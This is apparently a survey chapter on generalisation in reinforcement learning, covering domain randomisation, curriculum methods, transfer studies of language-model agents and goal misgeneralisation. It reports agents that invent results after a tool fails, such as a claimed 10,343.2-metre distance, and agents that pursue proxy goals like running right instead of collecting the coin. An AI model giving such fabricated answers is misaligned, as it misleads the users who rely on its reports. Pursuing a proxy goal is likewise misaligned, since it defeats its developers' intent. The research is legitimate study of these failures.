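The 20 per cent success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 51 per cent. When the best policy used cameras instead of the sensors, it never completed the full scramble.

Only the policies in the first two rows used equal computation, and their results differ little. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives a clearer comparison. After equal training, the policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 successes in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the policy with manually chosen ranges.

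Widening the ranges gradually helped in itself. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with wide ranges fixed from the start, learning took longer, and wider ranges slowed it further. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that large ranges can make training diverge, and its method starts widening the ranges only once the success rate is high enough.

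The hand's policy had a memory and could adjust to each cube during an episode, so the wide ranges did not force it into one cautious way of moving. In the slippery-floor example, a robot that could recognise the floor after a few steps could walk slowly if it was slippery and fast if it was not. Rapid motor adaptation, a later method for legged robots, trains a separate network to infer such conditions. However, a person still has to list the parameters, and automatic widening cannot extend the range of any that are left out.

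### Altering the images

Simulated images differ from real ones, just as simulated physics differs from real physics. Akkaya and colleagues therefore also varied lighting, materials and camera positions when training the network that located the cube. This variation raised the network's error in the cube's orientation from 4.0 to 6.5 degrees in simulation, but reduced it from 128.8 to 7.8 degrees on real images.

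Image augmentation is easier to apply and needs no control over the simulator, because it edits the images after the environment has produced them, for example by shifting them, changing their brightness or covering parts of them. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and found that placing randomly coloured rectangles over each image improved results on new levels. Two standard ways to reduce overfitting, a penalty on large weights and batch normalisation, also helped. Combining all three worked only slightly better than the best one alone, which suggests that they address much the same problem. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them.

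Augmentation assumes that the right action stays the same after the edit. Changing the background colour in CoinRun is harmless, but in a game where each key opens the box of the same colour, recolouring the objects separately would remove the information the agent needs. Mirroring an image is wrong unless the developer also swaps left and right in the actions.

### Choosing levels the agent can learn from

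An agent that trains on random levels spends much of its time on levels it always wins or always loses. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, instead return more often to levels where the agent's predictions of its own reward are wrong. During training, a value function V predicts the future reward from each state. The error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

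where r_t is the reward and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. The score of a level is the average size of these errors over an episode of T steps:

S = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |.

The inner sum adds the errors that follow step t, giving less weight to later ones, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The prediction settles near 0 on levels the agent always loses and near 1 on levels it always wins, and it is correct in both cases. On a level the agent wins half the time, the prediction is near 0.5, so it is wrong by about 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. High scores therefore mark levels at the edge of the agent's ability.

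The method ranks the levels by score and chooses each with probability proportional to (1/rank)^{1/β}. With three levels and β = 1, the probabilities are about 55, 27 and 18 per cent. The method also gives extra probability to levels that the agent has not played for a long time, because their scores are out of date. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same.

This improved results on new levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. Combined with the image augmentation method UCB-DrAC, it raised average test return more than 76 per cent above the standard baseline. The score can mislead when outcomes are random. If a door opens at random half the time, the predictions remain wrong even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

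### Building levels with an adversary

Level replay can only select from the levels a generator produces, and a random generator rarely places walls so that they form a real maze. A second network, called an adversary, could design the levels instead. If the adversary is trained to minimise the agent's reward, the easiest way to do so is to wall off the exit, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze.

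Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solved this problem with a second agent. In their method, PAIRED, the agent the developer wants to train is the protagonist, and the second agent is the antagonist. Both play each level θ, and the adversary tries to maximise the regret:

Regret(θ) = U_θ(antagonist) − U_θ(protagonist),

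where U is the return. In practice, the method uses the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average. The protagonist trains to reduce the regret, while the antagonist and the adversary train to increase it.

If solving a maze is worth 1, the adversary's reward is 0 − 0 = 0 for an impossible maze and 1 − 1 = 0 for a trivial one. For a maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist solves one time in five, the reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The adversary therefore gains most from mazes that are difficult but solvable, and has to find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

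Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising worst-case regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy must exist, and successes must always earn more reward than failures, by a margin larger than the variation within either group. Maximising average reward gives no such guarantee, because the average can be high even if the policy fails on rare levels.

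The guarantee applies to true regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on each level. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two agents that are still learning. If neither can solve a difficult maze, the estimate is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building it.

Later research has focused on better estimates of regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, especially in larger environments. Their own estimate did better in their experiments. *TRACED* (2025) adds a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what happens next in the level.

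*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead of regret, favouring levels that the agent solves some of the time. A common formula for learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is highest at p = 0.5 and zero for levels the agent always or never solves. The newer work still chooses levels by what the agent can learn, but casts doubt on the earlier ways of measuring this.

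### Large task spaces

The methods above mostly vary one game or one robot task, while DeepMind's XLand also varies the goals. Its generator combines three-dimensional worlds with goals such as "hold the purple sphere" or "stay out of the other player's sight", so an agent has to read its goal instead of learning a single one. Each agent played about 700,000 different games. The training system filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the current agent, much as level replay does.

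The agents trained in XLand earned at least some reward on nearly all the test tasks that people could solve, including hand-written versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, but earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. The approach also assumes that the tasks an agent meets later will be made up of the same basic elements as the generated ones. XLand's tasks all involve moving around and handling simple objects, so success on them is little evidence that an agent could do a task such as repairing a motor.

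### Cues that hold in every environment

A developer can also use the differences between training environments to find out which cues are reliable. For the robot that sorts heavy red blocks to the left, colour might indicate the correct side 90 per cent of the time in one workshop and 80 per cent in another, while its weight sensor is right 75 per cent of the time in both. If the robot trains on equal amounts of data from both workshops, colour is right 85 per cent of the time overall and looks like the better cue. But in a third workshop, where colour is right only 10 per cent of the time, a robot that relies on colour will sort 90 per cent of the blocks wrongly.

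Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to reject cues like colour. It looks for a representation Φ of the input and a predictor w that make the total error as small as possible, on the condition that the same w is the best predictor in every training environment. In symbols,

min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin_{w′} R_e(w′∘Φ) for every e,

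where R_e is the prediction error in environment e. If Φ keeps only colour, the best prediction for a red block is "left, with 90 per cent confidence" in the first workshop and "left, with 80 per cent confidence" in the second. No single w is best in both, so colour fails the condition. The weight sensor passes, because its reliability is the same in both workshops. The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty for violating it.

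Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on coloured images of digits with the same percentages. When the colours became misleading, ordinary training scored about 17 per cent and their method scored about 67. But in 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared it and similar methods with ordinary training on seven image collections, tuning them all equally carefully. None was clearly better than ordinary training overall.

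Choosing the strength of the penalty is difficult because a misleading cue still looks useful if the developer tunes on data like the training data. The method also cannot reject a cue that is equally reliable in every training environment, such as the position of CoinRun's coin. Both comparisons used image classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### Choosing a method

The table matches each method to what the developer knows about the coming change. Most of the methods can be combined.

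| What is known about the change | Method to try first | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New levels will come from the same generator | More training levels, with level replay if many are too easy or too hard | The generator never varies something that matters |
| A physical parameter will differ, and its value can be measured | Measurement, then randomisation over a narrow range | The measurement is wrong or the value changes later |
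| A physical parameter will differ by an unknown amount | Automatic widening and a policy with memory | The policy becomes cautious, or training takes too long |
| The physics will differ in ways the simulator cannot represent | Random forces on the joints, followed by tests on the real machine | The real effect is unlike the random forces |
| Only the appearance will change | Image augmentation or varied rendering | The edits remove information the agent needs |
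| Layouts may be much harder than random ones | Levels chosen by regret or learnability | The estimate misses difficult but solvable levels |
| The goals themselves will vary | A large task space with goals the agent can read | The new tasks use elements missing from the generator |
| A misleading cue varies between training environments | Well-tuned ordinary training, then a comparison with invariant risk minimisation | The cue is equally reliable in every training environment |

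## Training language-model agents to carry skills to new environments

Unlike a Procgen agent, a language-model agent starts from a model that can already follow instructions, plan a little and use a search box. Further training in one environment may strengthen these skills and improve performance in other environments, or it may replace them with habits that work only in that environment. Three 2026 studies measured both effects in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

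The two main training methods expose the model to different experience. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(a|h) over a set of demonstrations, which raises the probability of the demonstrated action a after the history h. If every demonstration went smoothly, the model never practises recovering from an error. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, including bad ones. All three studies used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the agent tries each task several times, here eight. Attempt i, with reward Rᵢ, receives the score

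Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success scores about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from.

### Training in one environment, testing in four others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. In WebShop the agent looks for a product that fits a customer's request, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items as in the game Minecraft. In the game ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it follows instructions such as "go to the yellow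 ball" in a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, with partial credit in WebShop and BabyAI.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
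| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 65.4 points, but raised scores in the other four environments by only 3.1 points on average. Across all five training environments, the average gain in the other environments was 3.4 points. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment, though some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, since TextCraft has only 100 test tasks and BabyAI has 90.

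The largest gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may have come from better use of search. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking the relevant facts out of long results. Skills were harder to transfer to ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives the agent no hint about what to change.

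The largest loss was in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. But the 3B model trained with the same lists improved in WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4, though it got worse in ALFWorld, from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on the list may therefore explain part of the 7B model's loss, but not all of it.

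Transfer within an environment was much stronger. The 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones, whereas Ferraz and colleagues' fine-tuned agents did badly on the hard ALFWorld tasks. These results are compatible because the studies defined hard tasks differently. Ferraz and colleagues used types of task left out of training. Xi and colleagues called a task hard if the untrained 7B model usually failed it, so their easy and hard tasks could be of the same type.

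### Learning environments in sequence

When a developer trains an agent in one environment and later adds another, the second stage of training may damage what the agent learned in the first. This is called forgetting. Xi and colleagues tested for it with the 7B model on all 20 ordered pairs of their five environments. The table shows how the score in the first environment changed.

| First environment | Score after the first stage | Average after a second stage elsewhere | Lowest of the four |
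|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 86.5 | 85.9 | 85.1 |
| SearchQA | 46.1 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| TextCraft | 80.9 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| ALFWorld | 92.0 | 88.8 | 85.6 |
| BabyAI | 88.8 | 89.5 | 88.6 |

The average loss was about two points, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting overall. TextCraft was an exception, losing nine points when SearchQA followed it.

Xi and colleagues also state that sequential training generally matches or exceeds training in the second environment alone. But in 15 of the 20 pairs in their detailed results, the sequentially trained agent scored lower in the second environment than an agent trained only there, and the average shortfall over all 20 pairs was 2.3 points. For example, an agent trained in ALFWorld first scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI.

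Further training can also lower performance in an environment the agent never trained in. The agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, but after further training in WebShop it scored 49.7, below the untrained model's 67.0. Its results in ALFWorld and WebShop were strong, so a developer who retested only those two environments would have missed the drop.

The order of training also affected scores. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while those trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues attribute the higher score to moving from an easier environment to a harder one, since BabyAI gives detailed feedback and SearchQA gives little.

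They also compared training in the five environments one after another with training on a random mixture of them. The final results were similar, although forgetting was more noticeable in ALFWorld and SearchQA during the long sequences. They tried only a few of the 120 possible orders. Both methods used all five environments, so the comparison measures how well an agent keeps several skills, but not whether more varied training would help it in a sixth environment.

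### What makes a good training environment

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied which properties of a training environment protect performance in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, ScienceWorld or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. The model could barely do WebShop or ScienceWorld at first, so they prepared two starting versions. One was briefly trained with reinforcement learning in WebShop. The other went through mid-training, a stage before the main reinforcement learning in which it imitated expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and a smaller number of model-generated attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

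They measured two properties by having the mid-trained model attempt tasks in each environment, with a limit of 50 steps:

- State richness is the average number of characters in the description of the current state.
- Planning complexity is the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50.

Each agent's total is the sum of its ranks by success rate in the environments where it had not trained, and the lowest total is the best. The last four columns give success rates in per cent.

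| Trained in | Characters | Steps | Sum of ranks | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training only | – | – | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

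After reinforcement learning, every agent did worse in the other environments than it had before, so "better transfer" here means a smaller loss. The two environments with the best ranks have both long states and long attempts, while WebShop has short attempts and ALFWorld has short states. Liu and colleagues conclude that richer states and harder planning help an agent keep its other skills.

Four environments are very few for such a conclusion. Robustness has a rank correlation of 0.4 with state length and 0.6 with attempt length. Ranking four environments at random would produce correlations at least that high about 38 and 21 per cent of the time, respectively. Liu and colleagues themselves call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

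The planning measure also mixes solution length with failure rate, so an environment can appear to require long plans simply because the model is bad at it. If the model solves a fifth of an environment's tasks in 10 steps each and fails the rest, which count as 50 steps each, the average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 steps, the same as ALFWorld's.

The most surprising result is that the agent trained in Sokoban kept a higher success rate in ScienceWorld than the one trained in ALFWorld (13.0 per cent against 10.0), although ALFWorld's chores resemble ScienceWorld's laboratory tasks much more than box-pushing does. Liu and colleagues infer that realism and similarity are not the main factors in how well skills transfer. However, the ALFWorld agent had learned more, gaining 60.6 points in its own environment against 35.7 for the Sokoban agent. When they trained in Sokoban for twice as long,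 the gain there rose to 68.4 points and the success rate in ScienceWorld fell to 9.7 per cent, which removed the advantage over the ALFWorld agent. The Sokoban agent stayed ahead in WebShop, with 36.9 per cent against 30.5.

These losses seem to contradict the small gains that Xi and colleagues found. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' 7B model but lowered the WebShop success rate of Liu and colleagues' model. One likely reason is that both of Liu and colleagues' starting models had already been trained in WebShop, so they had a recently learned skill to lose. Whether training in one environment helps or harms performance in another may therefore depend on what the model learned before, although the studies also used different model families and scored WebShop differently.

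### Adding irrelevant details

To test whether rich states protect other skills or merely correlate with their protection, Liu and colleagues changed the states and trained again. In half of the training attempts, they added text unrelated to the goal. An agent told to slice an apple might also read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a shopping page. The task, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. This method resembles domain randomisation, but it varies text instead of friction or lighting.

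The change raised success in 11 of 15 comparisons with ordinary training, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. The clearest improvement was for the mid-trained model trained in WebShop, whose success rate in ALFWorld rose from 17.0 to 25.8 per cent with the change. This was the only one of the 15 results above the model's level before reinforcement learning. In the other 14, the added text at best reduced the loss in success after reinforcement learning.

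Liu and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that state richness helps. It is good evidence that irrelevant text can help, but the reason may be different. The added text varied from one attempt to the next, so the agent may have benefited from learning to ignore things that change rather than from having more to read. Adding the same long, irrelevant paragraph to every state would help separate the two explanations. Too much added text made the tasks hard to learn, so Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the amount until performance in the training environment drops noticeably.

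### Reasoning before acting

Liu and colleagues also switched off reasoning, so that the agent chose an action without first writing out its thoughts. After training in Sokoban, the mid-trained model gained 60.7 points there without reasoning, compared with 35.7 with it, but its success rate in ALFWorld was 9.2 per cent instead of 20.0. Switching off reasoning reduced transfer most after training in ALFWorld, when the success rate in WebShop was 1.0 per cent without reasoning and 30.5 per cent with it.

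They suggest that an agent without reasoning learns quick associations that work only in the training environment, although several such agents were exceptions and did better when tested in Sokoban. More importantly, reasoning was off during both training and testing, so these agents may have done badly partly because they could not think through an unfamiliar task. Testing the same agents with reasoning turned on would show how much of the poor performance came from training.

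### The trade-off of mid-training

Mid-training helped the model retain its performance in the environments it covered. After reinforcement learning in Sokoban, the WebShop score of the version without mid-training fell from 34.4 to 15.0 per cent, while that of the mid-trained version fell only from 38.3 to 34.0 per cent. The WebShop examples in mid-training were model-generated attempts that had not been filtered for success, so even mediocre examples seem to have helped the model keep the skill.

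Mid-training had the opposite effect in Sokoban, which was not part of the mid-training mixture. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent with mid-training, but stayed about level without it, moving from 12.5 to 12.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore advise using as broad a mixture as possible when the target environment is unknown. Sokoban was the only environment outside the mixture, so it is unclear how general this decline is.

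### Changing one part of the task at a time

When an agent moves from a household game to a web shop, almost everything changes at once. To find out which changes hurt performance, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated service in which an agent answers questions about places in Beijing. The service has 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's coordinates from its name, and it uses invented names so that the model can't rely on memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 examples, by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, then changed the user's questions, the tools, the tools' replies, or the whole subject. They call the general problem of using tools under such changes OpenAgent.

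Renaming a tool is one of the simplest changes. In one test, `search_map_coordinates` became `search_for_map_coordinates`. A user asked for the distance between a pair of coordinates and a named place, so the agent first had to look up the place. The supervised agent called the old name, received an error, and then gave the distance tool made-up coordinates. In a similar lookup, the reinforcement-trained agent read the new name in the tool list and used it. The supervised agent's failure was not typical for such a small change. Its accuracy was 81.6 per cent with this tool renamed, compared with 82.3 per cent normally. Its accuracy fell further when the new name was a random code.

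Reversing the dependencies between tools is harder. In training, one tool turns a name into coordinates, another turns coordinates into a telephone number, and a third turns a telephone number into a name:

name → coordinates → telephone → name.

An agent that has a name and needs the coordinates makes one call. When every arrow is reversed, it must first find the telephone number, then use that to get the coordinates. The tool descriptions state the new order, but both types of agent often acted as if the old order still applied.

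The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. The middle rows all concern the tool that gives adult ticket prices.

| Change | Supervised | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Question reworded or made vaguer | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Question buried in irrelevant text | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Price tool has a random name | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Price tool's old name now belongs to a different service | 40.8 | 64.3 |
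| Price tool returns nothing | 45.8 | 50.0 |
| Price tool's error message names a replacement | 48.9 | 88.5 |
| Dependencies between tools reversed | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Subject changed to medical services | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The reinforcement-trained agent did much better than the supervised agent when the environment's replies included an explanation of what had changed. If an error message named a replacement tool, the reinforcement-trained agent usually switched to it, while the supervised agent often continued as if the original call had worked. Lv and colleagues attribute this difference to the demonstrations, in which no tool ever failed, so nothing in them trained the supervised agent to read replies critically.

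Reinforcement learning's advantage was small when a tool returned nothing or the dependencies were reversed, and supervised fine-tuning did better when only the question changed. The results therefore don't show that reinforcement learning generalises better overall, even within this one service. They also depend on the demonstrations, since demonstrations that included errors and recoveries might have produced a very different supervised agent.

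### Forced answers to unsolvable tasks

Some tasks become impossible, for example because the only tool that can calculate a distance has stopped working. In one such case, the supervised agent received the error and then claimed to have calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. The reinforcement-trained agent acknowledged that the tool was unavailable but answered with an assumed distance of 10,000 metres. It refused correctly in some other cases, though Lv and colleagues found low refusal rates for both training methods.

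The reward helps to explain the second failure. It was 0.8 times a score for the right answer plus 0.2 times a score for the right format. Every training task had an answer, so a correctly formatted refusal could earn at most 0.2, while a correctly formatted guess with probability q of being right would earn 0.2 + 0.8q on average. The agent could therefore learn that something was wrong and still have no incentive to refuse.

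The untrained model refused 12.2 per cent of unsolvable tasks. After 800 steps of supervised fine-tuning on solvable tasks alone, it refused 0.2 per cent. The training data can include examples of refusing unsolvable tasks to help preserve this useful behaviour.

### Training on disturbed examples

Lv and colleagues tested this remedy in a method they call perturbation-augmented fine-tuning. It replaces 30 per cent of the clean demonstrations with altered ones of three kinds:

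- In a feedback example, a tool reports an unexpected change halfway through the task, and the demonstration shows how to recover.
- In a refusal example, a necessary tool fails with no alternative, and the demonstration ends by declining to answer.
- In a renaming example, the tools have different names and reworded descriptions, but the task is otherwise normal.

The table shows results after 800 training steps on a difficult test chosen from each of four tiers. The Tier 1 test uses a familiar tool name for something else, the Tier 2 test gives an error message that names a replacement, the Tier 3 test reverses dependencies, and the Tier 4 test sets an unsolvable task. Accuracy losses are percentages of normal accuracy, not percentage points.

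| Training data | Tier 1 loss, % | Tier 2 loss, % | Tier 3 loss, % | Unsolvable tasks refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three kinds added | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| Refusal only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2 |
| Renaming only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1 |

In the first row, the Tier 1 loss of 50.4 per cent corresponds to a fall in accuracy from 82.3 to 40.8 per cent. With all three kinds of altered example, the loss was 4.1 per cent. The reinforcement-trained agent, which had no such examples, lost 29.6 per cent on the same test. For this change, the choice of training examples mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Lv and colleagues did not add disturbances to reinforcement learning, so the combination might do better still.

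The small Tier 2 loss suggests that the agent did not reach its 99.6 per cent refusal rate by refusing everything, because Tier 2 tasks also contain an error but remain solvable, and the agent usually solved them. It is uncertain whether the Tier 3 loss, which the method reduced to 9.8, came from the change to medical services or from reversed dependencies. The Tier 3 figure for clean demonstrations, 28.0, matches the loss Lv and colleagues report elsewhere for the change to medical services, but their separate test of reversed dependencies gives a loss of 51.8 per cent.

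Each kind of example mainly helped with the kind of change it resembled. Refusal examples taught refusal but did little for Tier 2, and feedback examples did the reverse. Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the variations in the test, so the agent could not simply memorise them, but training and testing shared broad categories of change. A developer therefore has to anticipate the type of change, even if not the exact instance, as with domain randomisation in robotics.

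### From small models to large ones

Xi and colleagues trained models of two sizes, which gives a first indication of how well such results hold for larger models. The average gain in other environments was almost the same, at 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, but the effects of individual training environments differed. TextCraft was the worst training environment for the smaller model, lowering its average score elsewhere by 0.7 points, and the best for the larger one. Training on BabyAI raised one model's WebShop score and lowered the other's. A list of good training environments that changes this much between 3 and 7 billion parameters is a poor guide for a frontier model.

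The settings are also simpler than most paid work. Lv and colleagues used tasks that take one to six steps in a service with 12 tools, although they found the same trends when they repeated many of the tests with a real map service in place of the distance tool. Frontier models learn from far more than one environment, so they are less likely to mistake the conventions of one website for general rules. Forced answers may be a more persistent problem, because a reward that never favours refusal gives large and small models the same incentive.

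Surge AI reports better transfer with a much larger model, though it supplies training environments to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the result. It trained the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on office-style tasks that typically need at least 25 to 40 rounds of tool use and combine programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet reader and a calendar. The table shows the improvement after supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, measured with one attempt per task.

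| Test | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training collection | 17.3 |
| Toolathlon | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | 3.5 |

The last three are public benchmarks, and the average gain on them is about a third of the gain on the company's own held-out tasks. For Xi and colleagues' 7B model, the average gain in other environments was about a twelfth of the gain in the training environment. Model size may explain this difference, but so may the similarity between training and test tasks. All of Surge AI's tests involve calling software tools, so they resemble its training tasks much more than a web shop resembles a household game. The training collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after the public benchmark with the largest gain. Surge AI states that none of the three public benchmarks overlapped with its training tasks or influenced its choices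 during training, but the tasks could still be similar in style. The gains on the other two public benchmarks are therefore stronger evidence of transfer than the gain on Toolathlon.

Surge AI had to change the reward before a large model could learn. When only complete success counted, 16.8 per cent of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts, and the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Giving partial credit for each requirement the agent met raised that share to 82.7 per cent.

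The paper's account of the trained model's behaviour suggests that a habit of completing tasks may have transferred, which would be useful with almost any set of tools. In a library task, the agent had to read four reports, compare them with a catalogue and write a file of changes. The original model and the model given only supervised fine-tuning both gathered the right evidence but never wrote the file. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote the file and checked it.

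An independent group could test this by training models of several sizes on the same collection and measuring their performance before and after training, on tasks similar to the training tasks and on very different ones. If size itself improves transfer, the larger models should keep more of their gain as the tasks become less similar. The tests should also include skills the models had before training and cases where the right response is to refuse, since a rise in average success could hide a loss in either.

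## Checking which goal an agent has learned

A cleaning robot in an unfamiliar house may bump into the furniture until its battery runs out, or it may drive skilfully to the corner that was always dirty in its old house and clean there, although the dirt is now somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a failure of capability and the second goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill but pursues a proxy goal. A skilled agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is stuck, and more driving practice will not correct its goal.

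"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to an agent if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They call a failure goal misgeneralisation only if the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new environment with a little tuning. Otherwise, they count it as a capability failure.

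### Why training scores cannot separate two goals

To illustrate the problem, Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. The customer, Alice, dislikes stops, night flights and high prices. The assistant looks for a scoring rule that predicts what she chose. The first three rows of the table show one of her choices, and the last two show a later choice added here for illustration.

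| Flight | Alice's rule: −price − 5 × stops − 3 if at night | Learned rule: price − 5 × stops + 2 if at night |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, no stops, night (chosen) | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Later: price 5, no stops, day | −5 | 5 |
| Later: price 9, no stops, night | −12 | 11 |

In training, both rules rank the chosen flight first because it is the only non-stop one, so the assistant's accuracy is perfect under either rule. When there are two non-stop flights to choose from, the learned rule picks the expensive night flight.

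More training choices of the same kind would not help, since both rules would predict all of them. Which rule the assistant learns depends on the training method's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as a network's random starting weights. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent signs of progress. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

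### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with CoinRun, the platform game in which agents must train on a few thousand levels to do well on new ones. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so lack of practice was not the problem. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

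The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places and ran the agent without further training. It still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always led to the coin during training.

Next, they trained agents with the coin at a random place in some of the training levels. When the coin was moved in just 2 per cent of levels, the failure became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2 per cent, a policy that only runs right would still collect 99 per cent of all coins in training if it hit half of the moved coins by accident. A developer would hardly notice the missing 1 per cent in the training score, but a difference of about that size was enough to steer training towards the coin.

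Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training seeds and got the same failure. Training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for their agents to find it anywhere. The amount of variation needed depends on the task, however. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find cheese in the top right corner. It kept using the location as a guide even when the cheese varied in position around that corner, until the region was quite large.

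An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so both groups also measured how often it passed through the position of an invisible coin. Shah and colleagues' agent reached the coin's position almost as often when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so it may have been weakly attracted to coins.

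The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent could also have learned "go to the wall" as its proxy instead of "move right". To test which it had learned, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies, so a tester who inspected only the critic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about where the agent was going.

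### Following a misleading partner

In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns reward for a correct visit and loses reward for a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present for part of the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left.

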